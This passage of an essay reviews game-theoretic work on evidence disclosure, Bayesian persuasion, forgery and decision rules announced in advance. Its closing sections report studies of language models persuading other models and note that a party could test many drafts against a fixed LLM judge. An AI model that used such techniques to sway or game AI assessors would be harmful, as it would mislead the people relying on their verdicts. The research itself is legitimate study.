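A penalty for hiding evidence reverses this effect. Suppose A would get only 0.2 by submitting its evidence and still get 0.3 by staying silent, minus a penalty of 0.1 for hiding it. Without B, A is again indifferent, because either choice leaves it with 0.2. With B present, A gets 0.25 on average by staying silent, or 0.15 after the penalty, so it does better to submit the evidence and get 0.2.

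In the first case, A expects B's evidence to help A, even though B submits only what suits B. This is because the assessor also learns from what B withholds. On average, what B submits and withholds moves the assessor towards the truth, and A thinks the truth is better for A than the assessor would infer from A's silence.

Kartik and colleagues give an example in which the assessor does worse with two opposed parties than with one. Each party has evidence 80% of the time, and the evidence is either moderate or conclusive. A lone party submits both kinds when they favour it. When an opponent joins, each submits only conclusive evidence, and the assessor's average squared error rises by about 2%, from 0.1864 to 0.19. In the same example, a slightly higher cost of disclosure allows an equilibrium in which the assessor does as well as it did with one party, because raising the cost discourages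 each party from disclosing but also encourages its rival to disclose.

When parties face a cost for concealing evidence rather than for disclosing it, adding a party always helps the assessor in this model, because the new party provides additional evidence and the old one discloses at least as much as before. Concealment costs can be large. In 2015, the US road-safety regulator fined Honda $70 million for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over eleven years. Kartik and colleagues expect disclosure costs to matter more in litigation, where lawyers have to sort and redact documents, and concealment costs to matter more where the law requires disclosure.

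Kartik and colleagues also consider opposed parties who may hold the same evidence, as A and B do in the compensation example. They find that each party discloses less than it would alone, even without any costs. In the example, A alone hides the document if it shows less than 24% of the claim. With B present, A hides it if it shows less than 31%, because silence now brings A a better award. The arbitrator's average squared error still falls, from 0.019 to 0.016, but Kartik and colleagues prove that some assessors facing other decisions would do better with only one party.

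### Parties who can exaggerate

Sanesi and Vaccari's main model deals with a case between verifiable evidence and cheap talk. Each party can misstate the facts, but a bigger distortion has worse consequences for that party, such as legal risk or damage to its reputation.

In one numerical example, the strength of a case can be any number, and the assessor should say yes if it is above zero. A lone party with true strength s gains s + 0.8 from a yes and loses 17.5 × e² by exaggerating its strength by e. If the assessor says yes to any reported strength of at least 0.1, a party with a true strength of −0.1 breaks even by exaggerating, since it gains 0.7 and loses 17.5 × 0.2² = 0.7. The assessor therefore says yes to some cases with a true strength below zero. If it instead requires a reported strength of about 0.21, only parties with a true strength above zero gain by reporting that much. Every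 verdict is then right even though many reports are inflated, because the assessor expects the exaggeration and sets the threshold to allow for it.

An opponent who can also exaggerate would spoil this. Near the borderline both parties sometimes misreport, and the conflicting reports lead the assessor into mistakes that the high bar would have prevented. A sufficiently sceptical assessor can therefore do better with one party than with two. Sanesi and Vaccari show that an assessor with the lower bar gains from an opponent who has enough to lose by misreporting. They conclude that having several sources and holding those sources to account are complements. This seems to me the right reading of the whole literature on opposed parties, since an opponent who loses little by lying is a poor check.

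### Unequal resources

A rich party can usually search harder than a poor one. With probabilities of 0.9 for A and 0.5 for B, the naive assessor makes 30 mistakes in 200 disputes, and 25 of them hurt the poorer party, B. The sceptical assessor makes 10 mistakes, all of which hurt A.

If the parties' resources are levelled so that both find the document with probability 0.7, the naive assessor still makes 30 mistakes, but the sceptical one now makes 30 as well, because silence no longer favours either side. The sceptical assessor's accuracy in this example depends entirely on the better-informed party. Helping the weaker party to search may be fair, but it would not reduce this assessor's mistakes until that party became the better informed.

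All of this assumes the assessor knows which party is better informed. If it wrongly thinks B is, it will decide for A whenever both are silent and make 50 mistakes, all against B, which is worse than tossing a coin. An assessor with no good idea of who had access to what should be reluctant to read much into either side's silence.

Unequal ability to find evidence can also mislead an assessor when both parties submit plenty. Suppose there are 20 relevant documents of equal weight, ten favoring each side, and A again finds 90% of its documents while B finds 50%. On average A submits nine and B submits five, so A's case looks nearly twice as strong. Dividing each party's count by its chance of finding a document gives ten on each side.

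### What neither party brings up

When both parties search for a document that favours B, the assessor sees it only if B finds it, even though A is more likely to have it. If the searches are independent, at least one party holds the document in 95% of disputes, but the assessor sees it in only 70%.

Some evidence lies where neither party would look. Suppose there is a 30% chance of this, and otherwise A and B have their usual probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 of finding a document that favours them. If both are silent, the chance that the document favours A is 0.37/(0.37 + 0.65), or 36%. An assessor who overlooked the blind spot would put it at 17%. A's silence is weaker evidence against A because even a thorough search may have missed the right place.

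A shared mistake is harder to detect than a shared gap. If the builder and the owner both rely on a survey made with a faulty instrument, neither knows there is anything to correct, and Lipman and Seppi's mechanism is never triggered. *Learning from Experts* (Valsecchi, 2018) reviews a related result for advisers whose statements nobody can check. If their observations contain noise, full revelation is impossible however many advisers the assessor consults. This noise is independent between advisers, so it could average out across enough of them if they were honest, but an error they all shared would not. The same worry applies to AI debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a weaker assessor, when both debaters are copies of one model.

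Both parties may also know about a piece of evidence and prefer to leave it out. *Competing Persuaders in Zero-Sum Games* (2020) shows why this is difficult if one side's gain is always the other's loss. In its model, either party can reveal everything, so in any equilibrium each does exactly as well as it would if everything were revealed. Leaving the evidence out therefore cannot make both better off.

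But searching for evidence costs money, so both parties can be better off if neither searches. Suppose an arbitrator splits a $100,000 claim evenly when neither side submits evidence, and either side can find the decisive document for $10,000. Before anyone looks, each side is equally likely to be in the right. If both search, each can expect $40,000 after costs, and if neither does, each gets $50,000. In a one-off dispute, each party has a reason to search secretly, because it can then expect $65,000 after costs. Half the time it wins the whole claim, and otherwise it hides the document and takes half. Law firms that face each other every month have more reason to hold back, since a firm that searches can expect the other to search next time.

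The threat of an outside penalty can lead both sides to withhold the same fact without agreeing to. If the city would fine both the builder and the owner for a wall that had no permit, neither will mention the missing permit, even in a bitter dispute over the wall's cost.

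## Evidence designed or arranged to persuade

A party can hide results that already exist, but many parties also decide which results will exist by choosing which tests to run, whom to interview and what to ask an expert. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) models an extreme case, in which a party designs the test freely but has to report the outcome fully and truthfully.

### How a rational judge comes to convict 60% when 30% are guilty

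In their example, a prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge wants a just verdict and convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. Both initially put the probability of guilt at 0.3, and the judge knows exactly how the investigation works.

With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict 30% of defendants. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and also incriminates innocent ones with probability 3/7. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

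| Result | Guilty | Innocent | Total | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incriminated | 30 | 30 | 60 | 50% |
| Cleared | 0 | 40 | 40 | 0% |

The judge convicts all 60 who are incriminated, although she knows that only 30 of the 100 are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions. (At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the model assumes that she convicts. Incriminating very slightly fewer innocent people would give her a definite reason to.)

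Her rationality does not protect her because Bayes' rule restricts only the average of her beliefs. Across all the possible results, they must average out to the 0.3 she started with: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3. The prosecutor can choose how to spread them around that average. A judge who is 50% sure convicts just as a judge who is 90% sure does, so he gets more convictions by making her only 50% sure in each case. He also gains nothing if she still suspects a defendant she acquits, so the 40 cleared defendants are certainly innocent.

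The judge gains nothing from this investigation. She convicts 30 innocent people, whereas without it she would have acquitted 30 guilty ones. Ignoring the result would not help her either.

Suppose instead that she considers a wrongful conviction nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, and so convicts only when the probability of guilt is at least 90%. The prosecutor's best investigation then incriminates the 30 guilty defendants and about 3.3 innocent ones. She convicts far fewer innocent people than before, but by her weighting those convictions are as bad as acquitting 30 guilty people, so she again gains nothing from the investigation.

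The prosecutor benefits because the verdict changes from acquittal to conviction once the assessor's probability of guilt reaches a threshold. If a plaintiff instead received damages in proportion to the probability the assessor assigned to the claim, the expected award would be 30% of the claim under every possible investigation. The plaintiff would then have no reason to design a misleading investigation, or to investigate at all.

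Kamenica and Gentzkow acknowledge that the duty to report every result is a strong assumption, but argue that it is sometimes realistic, since US prosecutors must disclose material evidence that favours the accused, and major medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling anyone. They also show that the outcome is the same if the prosecutor can conceal results, as long as the judge knows which investigation he ran and can verify what he reports. No other way of communicating with this judge, including lying to her, would get him a conviction rate above 60% in equilibrium.

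### Testing in secret

The assessor often does not know which tests a party ran. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2024) studies a party that gathers information privately and can misreport it only within limits. If the party has some message that would improve its position even when the assessor reads it as sceptically as possible, the assessor learns everything the party learned, as in unraveling. The party can then influence the assessor only by choosing not to find something out.

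When the prosecutor investigates in secret, the assessor can do better if less of the evidence is verifiable. If the prosecutor can prove exactly how strong his evidence is, he can still get his 60% conviction rate. In Escudé's model, the assessor does best when only conclusive evidence can be verified. A result that makes guilt 50% likely is then useless to the prosecutor because he can't prove it, so he finds out the truth and wins convictions against only the 30 who are guilty.

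This depends on the parties being able to prove the truth at no cost. If conclusive proof does not exist or is too expensive, an assessor who can verify only conclusive proof may receive no useful evidence.

### When a rival can run its own tests

*Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2016) adds a defence attorney who wants an acquittal and can also design an investigation. With both attorneys, the only equilibrium is full revelation, although neither wants it.

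Of the 60 incriminated defendants, 30 are guilty. The defence could commission a test that identifies just one of the guilty people. That leaves 59 defendants, 29 of them guilty, so the chance of guilt drops to 49% and the judge acquits them all. The prosecutor could respond with a test that clears one innocent person. That leaves 58 defendants, 29 of them guilty, and the judge convicts them all. One side or the other always gains from another test until nobody's guilt is in doubt. In the model, both attorneys choose their investigations at the same time, but the same reasoning rules out any equilibrium that leaves the judge unsure.

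The attorneys reveal less if they share an interest in secrecy. In another version of the trial, the only question is whether the CIA obtained a terrorist's confession legally, and both attorneys also want to keep the agency's methods hidden from other terrorists. If they care about this moderately (a weight of 16 in the model's formula), there is an equilibrium in which the judge's estimate of the probability that the confession was legal never goes below 25% or above 75%. If she starts at 30%, she convicts in a tenth of cases, and a quarter of those convictions are wrong.

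Competition can also reduce the information an assessor gets. *Competition in Persuasion* (Gentzkow and Kamenica, 2011) gives the example of two drug companies, each able to test only its own drug. Each drug works for a given patient with probability 0.2. Half of the patients always buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy it only if it is more likely than not to work. A test tells every patient whether the drug works for them. The table shows the share of all patients who buy from a company.

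| | Rival does not test | Rival tests |
|---|---|---|
| Company does not test | 25% | 40% |
| Company tests | 20% | 34% |

A company sells more by not testing, whatever its rival does, so neither tests. Each then sells to 25% of patients, although each would sell to 34% if both tested. If the companies could also test each other's drugs, each would want to expose the other's, and full revelation would be an equilibrium.

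The condition that makes the difference is that each party, whatever the others do, can single-handedly bring about any more informative outcome that all of them together could produce. Gentzkow and Kamenica call this "Blackwell-connected". They prove that it is exactly what is needed to guarantee, whatever the parties want, that they never reveal less by competing than they would by colluding. (The two outcomes may still reveal different things, with neither more informative overall.)

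Few real disputes meet this condition. A builder can usually test its own materials before the owner has access to them, and a software company can run experiments on its product that no outsider can repeat. The result also assumes that the assessor can review everything without spending time or effort, so that neither side can hide the other's tests among useless paperwork.

An experiment by Wu and Ye, reported in a paper also called *Competition in Persuasion*, offers some support for both theories. They found that a lone sender used a noisy test and that receivers followed its recommendations, much as Kamenica and Gentzkow predict. Two competing senders, disclosing publicly one after the other, revealed more in total than the lone sender did.

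### When choosing the best result helps the assessor

A researcher can also run an ordinary test many times and report only the best result. *Strategic Sample Selection* (Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2021) shows that a result selected this way can be more informative than a random one, if the assessor knows about the selection. This differs from the example of the three hand-picked certificates, where selection seemed to make the evidence worthless.

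Suppose a treatment is equally likely to do nothing or to raise patients' scores by two points. Untreated patients' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The researcher submits one treated patient's score, chosen either at random or as the highest of ten. The assessor accepts the treatment if the score is high enough.

| Score submitted | What the assessor believes it is | Score required | Useless treatments accepted | Useful treatments rejected |
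|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 1.0 | 16% | 16% |
| Best of ten | Best of ten | 2.6 | 5% | 4% |
| Best of ten | Random | 1.0 | 82% | 0% |
| Random | Best of ten | 2.6 | 0.5% | 73% |

An assessor who knows that it is seeing the best of ten scores makes about a quarter as many mistakes as one who sees a random score. Very high scores are rare in a normal distribution, so the best of ten usually falls about 1.5 points above the average, with a standard deviation of only about 0.6. The assessor can subtract the 1.5 points and get a more precise measurement than a random score would give. This did not work for the certificates because a pass is the highest possible result, and even a bad product had enough passes to fill the form.

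Selection makes the assessor less accurate when unusually high scores are more common. If the scores in this example follow an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, the assessor's average error rate rises from about 7% with a random score to 17% with the best of ten. Selection neither helps nor hurts if the scores follow a Gumbel distribution, because choosing the best of ten then shifts the distribution upward without changing its spread.

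The last two rows of the table show what happens when the assessor is wrong about whether a score was selected. If it treats a selected score as random, it accepts most useless treatments. If it assumes selection where there was none, it rejects most useful ones, which penalizes honest researchers. In a 2018 version of *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio and colleagues add that uncertainty about the number of results tends to hurt the assessor, although a selected result can still be better than a random one. An assessor may therefore learn more by asking how many times a study was run than by asking whether its result is genuine.

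### What happens when forgery gets cheaper

Everything above depends on the reported results being real. Suppose a document exists in 90% of cases where a claim is true and 10% of cases where it is false. Seeing it gives a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.1 = 9. Now suppose parties with false claims who lack the document forge it half the time, and nobody can detect the forgeries. The assessor will see it in 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55% of false cases, so the ratio drops to 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6.

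The table gives the assessor's confidence in the claim, starting from even odds.

| Share of those with false claims and no document who forge it | Likelihood ratio of the document | Confidence if the document is there | Confidence if it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 90% | 10% |
| 10% | 4.7 | 83% | 11% |
| 50% | 1.6 | 62% | 18% |
| 100% | 0.9 | 47% | 100% |

Even a 10% forgery rate cuts the ratio almost in half, because genuine copies are rare when the claim is false. Forgery also makes a missing document less damaging, because some parties with false claims who would have lacked the document now have a fake. In the last row, every party with a false claim has the document, so only a party with a true claim can lack it. This looks odd because the example assumes that parties with true claims never forge. If those who had lost their documents forged replacements, every party would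 have one, and it would not help the assessor tell true claims from false ones.

When forgery becomes easier, the forgery rate rises, but only up to a point if the assessor takes this into account. For example, suppose 30 of 100 claims are true, and genuine documents accompany 27 of the true claims and 7 of the false ones. An assessor who sees a document is 79% confident that the claim is true and accepts it. Parties with false claims can add 20 forgeries before this confidence falls to 50%. Beyond that, a document no longer wins the case, so there is no reason to forge one, but the 27 parties with true claims and genuine documents also lose.

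How close the parties come to that limit depends on how difficult and expensive forgery is, and on any penalty they face if caught. Software that generates convincing text and images probably makes many kinds of document easier and cheaper to forge, such as invoices, letters and site photographs. An assessor that still uses the old ratio of 9 will be overconfident even if it reads every document correctly.

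Sometimes it is unclear who controlled a report. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* gives the example of a firm that uses a central bank's report to decide how much to invest, but doesn't know whether a policymaker dictated it. The firm has to allow for both possibilities, much as the assessor does with a document that may be forged.

### Language models as persuaders

Designing evidence well takes calculation, and language models can do some of it. In *Information Bargaining*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave five models bargaining and persuasion problems, including versions about grading students and selling products. For 62 of the settings, the theoretical solution is known. Answers from OpenAI's o3 correlated with those solutions at 0.89, and answers from DeepSeek's R1 at 0.85. Three models without the same step-by-step reasoning scored between 0.28 and 0.49. So by the spring of 2025,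 a party that knew an assessor's threshold could probably have used a model to calculate something like the prosecutor's 3/7.

In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) measured how well one model, the sender, could persuade another, the receiver, to support a claim. They used 475 cases from four collections of human arguments. The receiver picked one of seven positions, from "strongly oppose" (1) to "strongly support" (7), and the sender had either one message or three rounds.

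When the receiver was a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-R1 gained an average of 0.23 points with one message and 1.27 over three rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gained 0.14 and 1.04, and GPT-4o gained 0.06 and 0.62. Cheng and You also used reinforcement learning to train a much smaller 3-billion-parameter sender. Training raised its three-round gain from 0.21 to 0.38 and improved its results against receivers it had not trained with.

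The gains depended heavily on the receiver. When the receiver was Mistral-7B, another small model, DeepSeek-R1 gained 1.48 points with a single message. Even before any training, the 3-billion-parameter sender gained 1.21 points, about five times DeepSeek-R1's gain against Llama. This suggests that Mistral was easy to persuade, whichever model sent the message.

These figures do not measure how often the receivers ended up wrong, because the claims were mostly matters of opinion. The receivers also saw only the messages and were not given a rule for what the sender would have written if the facts had been different, so the set-up was closer to cheap talk than to the prosecutor's investigation. The models all date from early 2025 or before, and current ones may well be more persuasive.

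Research in 2026 found that true statements can be arranged to produce false beliefs. For example, a builder might write that the owner changed the tile order on 3 March and that the work finished six weeks late. Both statements can be true even if the new tiles arrived on time and a missing permit caused the whole delay. Checking each statement separately would not reveal this, nor would it catch rhetoric that sways a human judge in a debate. The assessor would have to ask what else happened during those six weeks.

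## Decision rules announced before evidence is submitted

An assessor that decides how to interpret evidence only after receiving it must work with whatever the parties chose to send. It can instead announce in advance which submissions will win, and keep to that rule. Economists call this commitment. The rule may lead parties to submit more useful evidence than they otherwise would, but it may also bind the assessor to a verdict it would not choose after seeing the evidence.

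An assessor that chooses its decision rule well cannot do worse by announcing it before evidence is submitted, because it could always announce a rule that gives the verdicts it would have reached anyway. The gain depends on the case and is sometimes zero.

### Telling a party which evidence will count

*A study in the pragmatics of persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2006) analyses a party who can present only a few of the facts it knows. One example has five facts, which we can think of as five witnesses: Alice, Beth, Christina, Dan and Edward. Each is equally likely to support a contractor's claim or not, independently of the others. The assessor wants to accept the claim if at least three support it. The contractor knows what all five would say, but has time to call only two, and can call only those who support the claim.

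There are 32 equally likely combinations of views. If the assessor accepts any two supporters, it is wrong in the 10 combinations with exactly two, or 31% of the time. Suppose it instead announces that it will accept two women or two men, but not one of each. A contractor with three supporters always has two of the same sex, so every sound claim still succeeds. An unsound claim succeeds only if its two supporters are both women (three combinations) or both men (one combination), so the error rate falls to 4 in 32, or 12.5%.

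No rule can do better. For each of the ten possible trios of supporters, the assessor must either reject that trio's sound claim or accept some pair within the trio. Accepting a pair means accepting the unsound claim of a contractor who has only that pair. Each pair belongs to three trios, so three accepted pairs cover at most nine of the ten, and the assessor must make at least one more mistake.

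The sex of the witnesses is unrelated to the claim and matters only because the contractor knows the rule. If the contractor calls Alice and Dan, the assessor can conclude that there was no same-sex pair to call, and therefore no third supporter. Rejecting the claim is then correct, so the assessor has no reason to break its word. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when the verdict is yes or no and the number of possible situations is finite, every optimal rule has an equilibrium in which an assessor free to change its mind would still follow the rule.

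The announcement is still useful because it lets everyone know which of two equilibria to expect. Suppose everyone instead expects any two supporters to be enough, and contractors choose evenly among the pairs they have. Then 16 of the 26 combinations that produce two witnesses contain a third supporter, so accepting is sensible, and this is also an equilibrium. The assessor reasons correctly in both equilibria but makes two and a half times as many mistakes in this one.

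In another example, an assessor can find the best rule without announcing it. An applicant has two test scores, each equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, and deserves to pass if they add up to at least 1. The applicant may show only one. Passing anyone who shows at least 1/2 gives the wrong result a quarter of the time, while requiring 2/3 reduces this to a sixth, the lowest possible error rate. A sceptical assessor who has announced nothing would also require 2/3, on the assumption that the applicant is showing the higher score, t. The hidden score is then equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and t, so the chance that the two add up to at least 1 is (2t − 1)/t, which is at least one half when t is at least 2/3.

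### When commitment adds nothing

In *Evidence Games*, Hart, Kremer and Perry (2016) ask when this happens if the assessor sets an amount, such as a salary, instead of saying yes or no. In their main example, a dean wants to pay a professor what the professor is worth, and the professor wants as much as possible. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30.

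Without commitment, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. Those with bad evidence hide it among those with none, and the dean pays both groups their average, 50. The dean can't do better by announcing a salary scale in advance. To get professors to show bad evidence, the dean would have to pay at least as much for it as for silence. But professors with bad evidence are worth less than those with none, so any scale that pays them more moves both salaries in the wrong direction. The best scale is still 90 for good evidence and 50 for everyone else.

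Hart and colleagues prove that the equilibrium and the best announced scale give the same result whenever these conditions hold:

- The party wants the highest possible award, whatever the facts are.
- The party can submit all its evidence, or pass itself off as anyone who has only part of that evidence, but cannot fake any.
- The assessor's payoff rises as the award approaches the right amount and falls beyond it, and this remains true when the assessor is unsure of the facts.
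- A party that would get the same award either way discloses everything, and there is always a tiny chance that the whole truth comes out.

The last condition rules out equilibria in which professors submit nothing because the dean ignores evidence. Hart and colleagues give counterexamples showing that the result can fail if any one of these conditions is not met.

Hart and colleagues apply the theorem to the right to silence. In the United States, a criminal court may not hold a defendant's silence against him, which commits the court to ignoring something informative. They argue that courts should allow inferences from silence. But their argument covers only how closely verdicts fit the facts, and a right to silence may have other purposes, such as protecting suspects from pressure to confess.

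### When commitment helps

The first condition fails if a party can get more than it wants. Suppose half of professors have no evidence and are worth 60, and the other half have bad evidence and are worth 30. All of them want a salary as close as possible to 50, because higher pay brings duties they dislike. Without commitment, nobody shows anything and the dean pays everyone 45, which is wrong by 15 each time. If the dean instead commits to paying 30 for bad evidence and 75 for none, professors with bad evidence reveal it, since 30 is closer to 50 than 75 is. The dean is then wrong by 15 only half the time, but has to pay 75 to professors who are plainly worth 60.

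Glazer and Rubinstein give an example, with three possible verdicts, that would fit a funding agency. Suppose 40% of applicants need a large grant and 60% need a small one. Every applicant prefers a large grant to a small one and a small one to nothing, and only those who need a small grant can prove it. The agency gains 1 if it gives the right size, loses 1 if it gives the wrong size, and gets 0 if it gives nothing.

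The best rule gives a small grant to those who prove that they need one and nothing to the rest, which gives the agency an average payoff of 0.6. Everyone who submits no proof then needs a large grant, and the agency knows it, so it would like to relent and give them one. If applicants expect it to relent, those who need small grants hide their proof, and the agency's average payoff drops to 0.2. This case breaks the third condition, because for someone who needs a large grant, the agency would rather give nothing than a small one.

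A cap on submissions breaks the second condition. The *Hotelling Lectures* (2023), a set of slides on games with evidence, use the example of a pianist who can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece, and so cannot prove their full range. The contractor with five witnesses has the same difficulty, which helps explain why that case had a bad equilibrium for the announcement to rule out.

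The way real people behave may also give an assessor reasons to commit that the theorem leaves out. Osun and Ozbay (2021), in a paper also called *Evidence Games*, ran a simple version in the laboratory and found that commitment raised the average reward and made evaluations more accurate. Their explanation is that some people dislike lying and will share unfavorable evidence even to their own disadvantage, which an evaluator can use by committing to a suitable scale. It is unclear how far this applies to parties who submit through lawyers, or through software built to win.

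### A rule that reveals which side has more evidence

By announcing a decision rule in advance, an assessor can get information from two opposed parties whose submissions would otherwise contain none. Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, treated debate as a mechanism that a listener designs to extract information from two informed debaters. Heckett and Conitzer give a general framework for such rules and work out how well they can perform.

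Their debate game consists of a list of possible scenarios, the probability of each, the submissions open to each party in each scenario, and the assessor's payoff from choosing either party. The assessor publishes a policy that gives each party's chance of winning for every possible pair of submissions. The parties then make one submission each, at the same time, and either may submit nothing. (A debate with several rounds also fits, if a "submission" is a full plan for what to say in every round.)

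The error of a policy is what the assessor loses, on average, by not always choosing the right party:

error = sum over scenarios of P(s) × d(s) × w(s).

Here P(s) is the probability of scenario s, d(s) is the loss from choosing the wrong party in that scenario, and w(s) is the wrong party's chance of winning when both parties play as well as they can. If the loss from every wrong choice is 1, the error is the probability that the wrong party wins.

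In the minimum-wage example, with 32 cases against 8, the politician learned nothing from the four that each economist cited. But there are 35,960 ways to choose four cases from 32, and only 70 ways to choose four from 8. Suppose the politician publishes one random ranking of all the sets of four that either economist might submit, and promises to side with whoever submits the higher-ranked set. Each economist submits the highest-ranked set available to them. Each of the 36,030 available sets is equally likely to rank highest, so the economist with 8 cases wins with probability 70/36,030, or about 0.2%.

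The table shows how often the side with fewer cases wins, calculated with the same formula for other records of 40 cases and other numbers of citations.

| Cases that each side must cite | 32 against 8 | 24 against 16 | 22 against 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40% | 45% |
| 2 | 5% | 30% | 40% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 15% | 29% |
| 8 | under 0.001% | 1.7% | 12% |

Asking for more citations helps because the number of possible sets grows much faster for the side with more cases. But the 0.2% also depends on a very lopsided record. If the cases split 22 to 18, the rule is wrong 29% of the time with four citations.

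Heckett and Conitzer also describe a version that is easier to picture, in which the politician says that cases from countries with seven-letter names will be more impressive. Suppose one case in five qualifies. The economist with 32 cases can fill all four places with qualifying ones about 91% of the time, compared with about 6% for the economist with 8. The length of a country's name has nothing to do with minimum wages, but an economist with more cases to choose from can more easily meet an arbitrary demand. An irrelevant criterion may even be better than a relevant one if the relevant one favours one side's cases for reasons unrelated to the answer.

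The politician has to announce the rule before the economists choose their evidence. Otherwise neither economist will look for seven-letter countries, and the number that turn up will be a matter of luck. As with the five witnesses, most of the benefit comes from the announcement rather than from a promise to follow the rule. Once the economists know the rule, the politician would usually want to follow it anyway, since the side that meets it better probably had more to choose from.

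### What the two sides know about each other

The ranking works even if neither economist knows what the other has. Heckett and Conitzer call this the private information case. They call it common knowledge when each economist knows what the other could submit, and the politician can then do better still.

For this case, their rule "highlights" each possible submission at random, with a probability of about 0.45%. A highlighted submission beats one that is not highlighted, and for every pair of highlighted submissions the politician flips a coin in advance and publishes the winner. The economist with 8 cases has no highlighted submission about 73% of the time, and rarely has more than one or two. The other economist has about 160 highlighted submissions and knows which ones the opponent could use, so that economist can almost always find one that beats them all. The error is at most 0.0035%.

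Let r be the number of submissions the right party can make divided by the number the wrong party can make. With common knowledge, the smallest possible error shrinks faster than one over any power of r. With private information, the random ranking gives an error of 1/(1 + r), and Heckett and Conitzer construct a game in which no rule has an error below 1/(2r).

They also find that extra evidence can hurt the right party when information is private. Suppose the possible submissions are rock, paper and scissors, and the right party always holds only the one that beats the wrong party's. The assessor can then apply the usual rules of the game and never be wrong. If the right party instead holds all three, it can no longer infer which one the wrong party has, and every decision rule is wrong at least a sixth of the time.

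Finding the best rule is hard in general. A computer can calculate the error of a given policy in polynomial time in the length of the game's description. But deciding whether any policy has zero error is NP-complete, so a fast general method for it would also give fast methods for thousands of other problems that have no known ones. A full policy can also be enormous. If the politician recognises 200 historical periods, there are about 65 million sets of four, and the policy is a table with 65 million rows and 65 million columns. The random ranking avoids searching for the best rule, and instead of printing a list, the politician could publish a short formula that gives every set a random-looking score.

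### What the counting rule assumes

The ranking measures how many submissions each side has available, so it gives the right answer only if the right side has more. In the minimum-wage example, the right side has more by definition, because the politician wants to know which outcome was more common. In most disputes, one submission can outweigh many others, as when a signed delivery note outweighs thirty letters of complaint, and the ranking would not account for this.

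The rule also assumes that both sides search equally well. Suppose the right side has 12 supporting items but finds only 6, while the wrong side has 8 and finds them all. The right side can then form 15 different sets of four and the wrong side can form 70, so the wrong side wins 82% of the time. Splitting one study into five reports or counting the same event twice would have a similar effect. If new items are easy to produce, the rule mostly measures how much effort each side made. It therefore suits questions where somebody has fixed in advance what counts as one item and the assessor can check each one.

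### Scoring systems that do not reward silence

Many automated assessors score applicants on a list of features, such as income, debts and test results. In *Classification with Strategically Withheld Data*, Krishnaswamy, Li and colleagues (2021) study how to train such a system when applicants can leave features blank and some are missing for innocent reasons.

One paper considers college applicants who may report scores from either or both of two tests, the SAT and the ACT. Suppose that, if everyone reported honestly, a college would accept an applicant who has only a high ACT score but reject one who also has a low SAT score. Applicants with a low SAT score will then leave it out. The best the college can do in this example is reject everyone who reports only a high ACT score, including those who never took the SAT. If applicants then stopped hiding scores, the college would be tempted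 to accept ACT-only applications again and the hiding would resume, so the college has to keep to its rule.

Krishnaswamy and colleagues call a classifier truthful if removing a feature can never turn a rejection into an acceptance. They offer three ways to build one:

- MINCUT treats every combination of features as a point in a network, and finds the cheapest way to divide the points into accepted and rejected without breaking the truthfulness condition. It is optimal if the distribution of applicants is fully known, but does badly when there are many features and few examples of each combination.
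- HILL-CLIMBING trains several classifiers, each of which needs a particular set of features and rejects anyone who lacks one. An applicant succeeds if any of them says yes, so reporting more can only help. Training goes round the classifiers in turn, fitting each to the applicants that the others reject.
- IC-LR is a form of logistic regression, a standard method that adds up weighted features and accepts if the total is high enough. It codes every feature as zero or more, counts a blank as zero and allows no negative weights, so a blank can never raise the total.

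Krishnaswamy and colleagues tested these on credit data from four countries, with equal numbers of good and bad applicants, so guessing would be right half the time. They deleted 20% of the values at random to represent innocent gaps. The table compares IC-LR with ordinary logistic regression that fills each gap with an average or most common value. Both methods used all the features, with numerical ones sorted into bands.

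| Data set | Ordinary method, honest applicants | Ordinary method, applicants hide features | IC-LR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 81% | 72% | 81% |
| Germany | 66% | 55% | 65% |
| Poland | 78% | 50% | 77% |
| Taiwan | 70% | 50% | 67% |

Removing the incentive to hide features lowered accuracy by at most three percentage points, while ignoring that incentive lowered it by between 9 and 28. MINCUT scored between 50% and 55% in the same test. With only four features, HILL-CLIMBING was the most reliable of the three, though the ordinary method sometimes did just as well because the values it filled in happened to count against applicants and gave them no reason to leave anything out.

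The applicants in these tests were simulated and always found the best features to hide. Real applicants might not. The method also needs training data from people who reported honestly, and an assessor whose past cases came from self-interested parties lacks such data. Krishnaswamy and colleagues acknowledge that truthful classifiers may hurt people who have more gaps for innocent reasons, such as immigrants with no credit history. This unfairness, like that to the contractor with the burnt records, is hard to avoid, because if applicants could succeed with a blank form, everyone would submit one.

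### Whether an AI assessor can commit

A human arbitrator who promises to follow a rule may change their mind, and the parties often cannot tell. An operator can fix an LLM judge's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), prompt and settings before anyone submits evidence, and publish a digital fingerprint of all three. An auditor could later rerun the case and check that nothing changed, which makes the promise more credible than most people's. The promise lapses if the provider updates the model, and it covers only the software. In the American Arbitration Association's system, a human can rewrite the draft award, so the final decision could change even if the model did not.

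Committing to a model in advance is also different from announcing a rule that people understand. The contractor with five witnesses knew exactly which pairs would succeed. Nobody, including the people who run a language model, can write down what it will conclude from every possible forty-page file. But a party with a copy of the model can test as many drafts as it likes before the deadline to see what the model concludes from each.

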